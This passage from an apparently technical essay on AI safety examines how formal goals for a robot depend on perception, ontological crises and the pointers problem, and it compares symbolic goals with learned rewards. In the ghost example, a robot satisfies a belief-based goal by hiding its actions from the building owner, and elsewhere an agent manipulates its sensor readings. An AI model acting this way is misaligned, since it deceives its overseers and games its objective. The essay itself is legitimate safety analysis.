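A formal proof may not reveal the problem either. A proof of φ doesn't rely on the door being locked, so a monitor that checks the proof's assumptions would have no assumption about the door to check. A proof that the robot never enters D would include that assumption, and the monitor could raise an alarm when it fails. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could help by generating cases in which two candidate specifications give different results. This would expose the problem only if one of the candidates mentions D.

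The formula may also be wrong from the start. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that translations from ordinary language into formal specifications are usually syntactically correct but often have the wrong meaning. Verification against a specification with the wrong meaning gives false assurance.

### Guarantees that depend on measurements

The goal depends on perception only through L, but other parts of the system use sensor data separately from L. A trained policy has to recognise where things are, and a verifier needs an estimate of the current state. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026) points out that formal guarantees for robots are only as reliable as the state estimate, and that the same changes in environment degrade both the guarantees and the policy.

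Dalrymple and colleagues show how to include such errors. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property that the verifier has proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.1%, this is 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. The limit has to hold in every state the robot reaches, so a low average error rate isn't enough if the reader is always wrong at the water cooler.

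Proponents also point out that a model can be vague without being false. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50. Such a model is a "sound overapproximation", because it allows for everything that can really happen and perhaps more.

The designer can treat labels the same way. For the office formula, the reader should report a decoration whenever there might be one, and report coffee or the office only when their presence is certain. Reporting extra decorations or missing some coffee can make φ false, but never true. Any walk that satisfies φ under these cautious labels therefore also satisfies it under the true ones. If a formula requires the robot to reach a symbol at one point and avoid it at another, the designer can use two symbols, such as "certainly coffee" and "possibly coffee".

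The drawback is that the robot abandons tasks it could have done. In a corridor 3 cells wide and 12 cells long, with a 20% chance of a false decoration in each cell, there is a 9% chance that at least one row is completely blocked, assuming the errors are independent. The designer still has to show that the reader never misses a real decoration, which no proof about the formula can establish.

### Repair requires a judge

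Most people can label a coffee machine in a picture. It is much harder to decide whether a chatbot's advice is "harmful", a symbol that Dalrymple and colleagues describe. The answer can depend on many facts about the person and the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. If two careful people label 10% of the replies differently, a designer can't meaningfully claim that the reader has an error rate of 1%.

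A dispute about DNA synthesis machines shows one way to deal with this. Dickson argues that nobody can prove a DNA sequence harmless, because precisely predicting a new virus's effects would require simulating a whole human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes of a single minimal cell, and a body has an estimated 36 trillion cells.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replaces "harmful" with the narrower question of whether any protein the virus encodes can help it enter a human cell. In principle, a program could check each viral protein against each protein on the cell's surface. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies. Dalrymple and colleagues call such tests conservative, meaning that passing them is sufficient but not necessary for safety.

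However, the narrower test is conservative only for infection by a virus. Dickson mentions that someone could also insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA, which the test wouldn't cover. The new symbol is easier to check, but the designer has to justify using it in place of the original.

Symbols are easiest to check in software and mathematics, where the objects are already formal. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) notes that the gap between model and world can effectively disappear when a program checks a mathematical proof. The UK research agency ARIA, which funds work on the framework by Dalrymple and colleagues, has moved its programme in this direction. It cancelled one technical area, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, and expects to begin with cybersecurity and microelectronics. ARIA (2025) gives faster feedback as one reason, but the change also avoids much of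 the difficulty of grounding.

### Mapping a new model onto the old one

Even a perfect judge can't label a symbol that has lost its meaning. De Blanc, who described ontological crises in 2011, proposed carrying a goal into a new model of the world by translating the new model's states into those of the old one.

In his example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it tries to move past an end. Its sensor shows whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal gives location 4, the right end, a value of 1 and every other location a value of 0. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five locations.

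Write T₀ and T₁ for the matrices that describe the effect of an action in the old and new models, and A₀ and A₁ for the matrices that give the sensor readings. The method looks for two translations, κ from new states to old ones and λ from old states to new ones, so that:

- λT₀κ is close to T₁ for each action, which means that the agent can translate its state into the old model, predict the result there and translate it back
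- κT₁λ is close to T₀ for each action
- A₀κ is close to A₁, and A₁λ is close to A₀

Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), measures each mismatch between a distribution p and its approximation q, and is 0 if they are equal. De Blanc's program started from random translations and improved them step by step. The best result of ten runs gave this κ:

| Old location | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
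|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each column shows which old locations a new location corresponds to. The new middle location corresponds about half to old location 2 and half to old location 3. To translate the goal, the agent averages the old values using the weights in each column, which gives 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, so it goes to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect.

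The translation is less accurate in the middle. If the agent moves right from new location 3, it should arrive at location 4, but going through the old model and back gives location 4 a probability of only 36%, with 50% for location 5 and 14% for location 3.

This matters if the goal concerns the middle of the corridor. If a charger stood at old location 3, the translated values would be 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0, and the agent would go to new location 4. But if the location it had overlooked lies between the charger and the right end, the charger is really at new location 3. The sensor gives the same reading at both locations, so the agent can't determine from the two models which one has the charger.

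De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large models. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same, and he leaves new sensors to later work. The method therefore can't translate a goal from a position sensor to a camera, but it might help if the robot keeps its camera and learns a better model of the building.

### What should "diamond" mean?

LessWrong's *Ontology identification* describes an agent that must turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, measured by the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. This definition seems much more precise than "harm", but it still uses the concept of an atom.

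Suppose the agent can consider only universes in which atoms are the basic objects. When it observes quantum effects, its simplest explanation may be that a giant computer, itself made of basic atoms, is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to the agent's camera. The agent then tries to make diamonds in the imagined universe that contains the computer. Real diamonds no longer affect its calculations, even though nobody has changed the goal.

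A sensible agent would presumably decide that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, together with its electrons. But it would then learn that carbon has isotopes, such as carbon-12 with six neutrons, carbon-13 with seven and carbon-14 with eight. All three form the same bonds, and the old definition doesn't specify which isotopes count.

Existing diamonds provide some evidence that defining carbon by its six protons fits past use better than counting only carbon-12. About 98.9% of natural carbon is carbon-12, and nearly all the rest is carbon-13. If only carbon-12 counted, an atom and its four neighbours would all have to be carbon-12, which has a probability of 0.989⁵, or about 95%. This definition would therefore exclude about 5% of the atoms in diamonds that everyone already accepted.

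Carbon-14 is so rare that past use of the word "diamond" does little to settle whether a diamond made of it counts. Carbon-14 is also radioactive, and half of it turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. Such a diamond could suit someone who wants a ring, but not someone who wants the diamond to last 100,000 years, so whether to count it depends on what it is for. LessWrong compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person in the sense that matters morally, which someone would still have to decide even if they knew everything about the chimpanzee's brain.

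The page suggests writing a program that finds carbon by its structure, for example by looking for clusters of particles that each bond to four similar clusters in a tetrahedron. The agent could run the program again whenever its model changes. If several things match, it could ask its programmers which one to use. But "programmer" is also a term in the old model, so the agent may have trouble identifying its programmers in the new one too.

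A similar problem could arise long before an agent discovers new physics, because a learning system may find a more efficient way to represent diamonds. If a labelling function detects "coffee" from certain units in a neural network, retraining that network on images from a new camera could change what those units represent.

### Things that exist only in someone's model

John Wentworth describes a related difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). His argument has these steps:

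1. People's models of the world contain things they infer from what they see and hear, such as trees and other people's feelings.
2. People value these things, not the patterns of light and sound that reach them. They also want their friends to be happy, not just to look happy.
3. Some of the things in a person's model may not exist.
4. If an AI system uses the person's model, its predictions may be wrong. If it uses a better model, the things the person values may not be defined there.

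Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. Suppose the building's owner asks the office robot never to disturb the ghost in the archive, and the designer writes this as G ¬disturbed. Since there is no ghost, "disturbed" is never true, and the robot satisfies the formula whatever it does. If the designer instead defines "disturbed" as true when the owner believes the ghost has been disturbed, the robot can satisfy the formula by hiding what it does in the archive from the owner.

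Trees are different because, as Wentworth points out, even an alien with a very different model could notice that they form a repeating pattern and that examining one tree helps to predict others. The thesis *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016) likewise argues that ontology identification covers several problems of different difficulty. Some come from changes in the level of detail, and others from the physical or social context.

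### Finding, revising or hedging the old terms

One reply is to look for the old concept inside the new model. *Natural Latents* (2025) studies when this is guaranteed to be possible. Roughly, a variable is a natural latent of two parts of the world if it can be worked out from either part alone and if, once it is known, neither part gives any further information about the other.

The temperature of a tank of water is approximately such a variable. A thermometer in either half can measure it, and once it is known, the molecules in one half provide almost no further information about those in the other. If a new theory uses hidden variables to explain how the halves are related, those variables must contain the temperature, whatever the theory's basic objects are. De Blanc's agent, which keeps a region at a certain temperature, could therefore retain its goal even if its new model had no atoms.

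The result doesn't help with ghosts or determine whether carbon-14 should count. The agent also has to work out which natural latent each word refers to. For "coffee", that may still require some labelled pictures.

A second reply is to let people revise the terms. The agent reports that "carbon" now has several possible meanings, and its users choose one. This is reasonable for isotopes, but the protection then comes from the users, because the fixed formula no longer determines the goal by itself. This approach also works only if the agent notices the ambiguity. LessWrong's entry on ontological crises warns that a change in an agent's goals could go undetected until something goes wrong.

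The agent can also act cautiously wherever the possible meanings disagree. Let L₁, …, L_k be labelling functions for the different meanings. The agent chooses only plans whose expected histories satisfy the formula under all of them. For example, a diamond of pure carbon-12 counts under every definition above, so the agent can make one without anyone having to decide about carbon-14, although separating the isotopes adds work. If the goal is to avoid destroying diamonds, the agent should instead protect anything that counts as a diamond under at least one definition.

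Caution fails if the list leaves out the right meaning. It also fails if no plan satisfies every meaning on the list, in which case the robot has to ask.

### Comparison with a reward learned end to end

A neural network can also learn to compute a reward directly from images, without symbols, but the reward still depends on perception. De Blanc notes that an agent whose goal refers only to its sensor readings has no ontological crisis when its model changes, because the readings keep their format. But a new camera changes the readings, and the agent may find ways to manipulate them.

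| Situation | Formula with learned readers | Reward learned end to end |
|---|---|---|
| New camera | new labels for the symbols in the formula | new judgements of images or attempts |
| Robot delivers water instead of coffee | the record shows a false "coffee" label | the record shows a high score |
| New task with familiar objects | new formula, same readers | new judgements |
| Condition that nobody wrote down | missing | learned if the examples include it |
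| Task that people recognise but can't define | may have no suitable symbols | can learn from examples |

The last two rows are advantages of end-to-end learning. If people score videos of deliveries, they will probably give a low score when the robot spills the coffee, even if nobody has thought of a symbol for spilling. But the network can't learn from situations that never occur in its examples. Videos from the old building wouldn't teach it to stay out of the server room any more than the formula did.

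Dalrymple and colleagues object to learned rewards because even unlimited data of most kinds can't identify a unique reward function, and because people usually can't interpret the function that is learned. The ambiguity also affects symbols learned from reward alone, as the renamed symbols and Putnam's argument showed. Labels for each symbol reduce the ambiguity. In the Ground-Compose-Reinforce experiments, learning symbols from labels took far less data than learning whole tasks.

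Symbolic goals and learned rewards differ in degree in how easily they can be inspected. A tester can move one object in an image and see whether a learned reward changes, as Luo and colleagues did. If one network produces all the symbols, retraining it to recognise a new coffee machine may also affect when it applies the symbol "office". A designer who wants to repair symbols separately should use separate networks, or retest all the symbols after each repair.

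### Findings that would favour each side

A useful experiment would train both kinds of system in one building and then change the camera and the building. Each system would receive the same number of hours of human labelling, and independent judges would decide how often the robots did what people wanted.

If the symbolic system succeeded more often, that would support the argument that the symbolic layer protects the goal, especially if tests of the separate readers had predicted most of the remaining failures. Equal or better results from the end-to-end reward would support its defenders. Some tasks should include conditions that the designers were not told about, because otherwise the test would favour written formulas.

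The causes of the symbolic system's failures also matter. Better readers can fix failures that come from wrong labels. But if most failures come from missing conditions, or from judges applying the same symbol differently, the critics are right that the difficulty has moved and that more labels can't remove it.

To test the effect of changes in the model of the world, researchers could train several networks with different designs on the same scenes and look for "cup" or "coffee" in each. If a program that finds the concept in one network also finds it in the others with few or no new labels, that would support the first reply. If definitions that agree on all the old scenes often lead to different plans in new ones, that would count against it, because a fixed formula would then leave much of the goal undecided.
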